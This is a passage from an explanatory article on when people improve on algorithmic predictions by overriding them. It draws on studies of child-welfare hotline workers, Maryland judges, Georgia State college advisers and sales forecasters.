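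The study also measured the workers' decisions against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the children. It therefore shows that workers resisted miscalculated scores, but not that they would improve on a model that was working properly. Outcomes would have been hard to use because the county takes a child into care only after an investigation, so when a worker decides not to investigate, nobody can see what an investigation would have led to.

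De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of judges in Maryland, where human errors had led to incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. If they were good at spotting errors, they should have caught both kinds, so some of their apparent success may have come from preferring shorter sentences.

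### College advisers

The advisers at Georgia State University had even more freedom than the call workers, because the software only flagged students and left the advisers to decide what to do. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together. This is close to a literal broken-leg case, and the student's enrolment records would not have shown the condition.

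Georgia State tested the programme in a randomised trial with 1,037 students. After six years, the graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher among students in the programme than among those with ordinary advising. However, the programme combined software alerts with specially trained advisers and regular reviews of each student's plans, so the trial doesn't show how much the advisers' discretion added. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the wider trial to find a significant benefit.

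Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swap test from the emergency-room study to look for the advisers' contribution. They paired students who had looked nearly the same at enrolment and swapped the records of what the adviser had done for each. Five of 20 kinds of action had a relationship with students' later results that the enrolment records could not explain. Students who had help with a degree plan were more likely to get high grades, and those who received a recommended timetable were more likely to stay enrolled. The other three actions, such as asking a student to make an appointment, were followed by lower grades.

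Advisers may have called in students who were already struggling, so lower grades don't mean the appointments did harm. The good results are ambiguous too, because a student who plans to return next term is more likely to ask for a timetable. Recommending a timetable would therefore predict enrolment even if the advice were useless. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes is enough to tell whether the appointments caused these results without further assumptions, so they also read the advisers' notes.

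Their estimate that advisers plausibly used outside knowledge in two-thirds of their interventions is generous, because it counts every use of the five actions (5,615 out of 8,385) as though an adviser who showed expertise in some cases had shown it in all. The researchers also didn't have the software's past predictions, so they couldn't tell how often the advisers had disagreed with it.

### Why some overrides helped

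Sales staff knew about the promotions and still made the forecasts worse, so knowing about a specific event was not enough to make an override work. Overrides seem to work better when people also know roughly what the right answer is. Trapero and colleagues suggest that downward adjustments outside promotions did well because staff knew when a promotion had ended and could return the forecast to its earlier level. They had already seen that level, but had to guess how far a new promotion would raise sales. The hotline workers could similarly look up the history that the model had got wrong.

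People had extra information in almost every setting, including those where overrides did harm. All the judges received the same kind of report, and most would have predicted better without the additional facts in it. The better judges differed from the rest by relying on the facts that mattered. The hotline workers could more easily tell which facts mattered, because the model's designers had already decided that a family's history was important.

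The evidence on feedback is less clear. None of these studies compared people who received good feedback with people who didn't, and the sales staff showed no obvious improvement even though they got new figures every month.

Judges may read in the newspaper that someone they released was dangerous, but they get no sign of a mistake when they detain someone harmless. A judge who learns from this feedback will tend to detain more people, even if the original decisions were too strict. More experience would not correct this, which may be one reason it made no detectable difference to how well the judges did.
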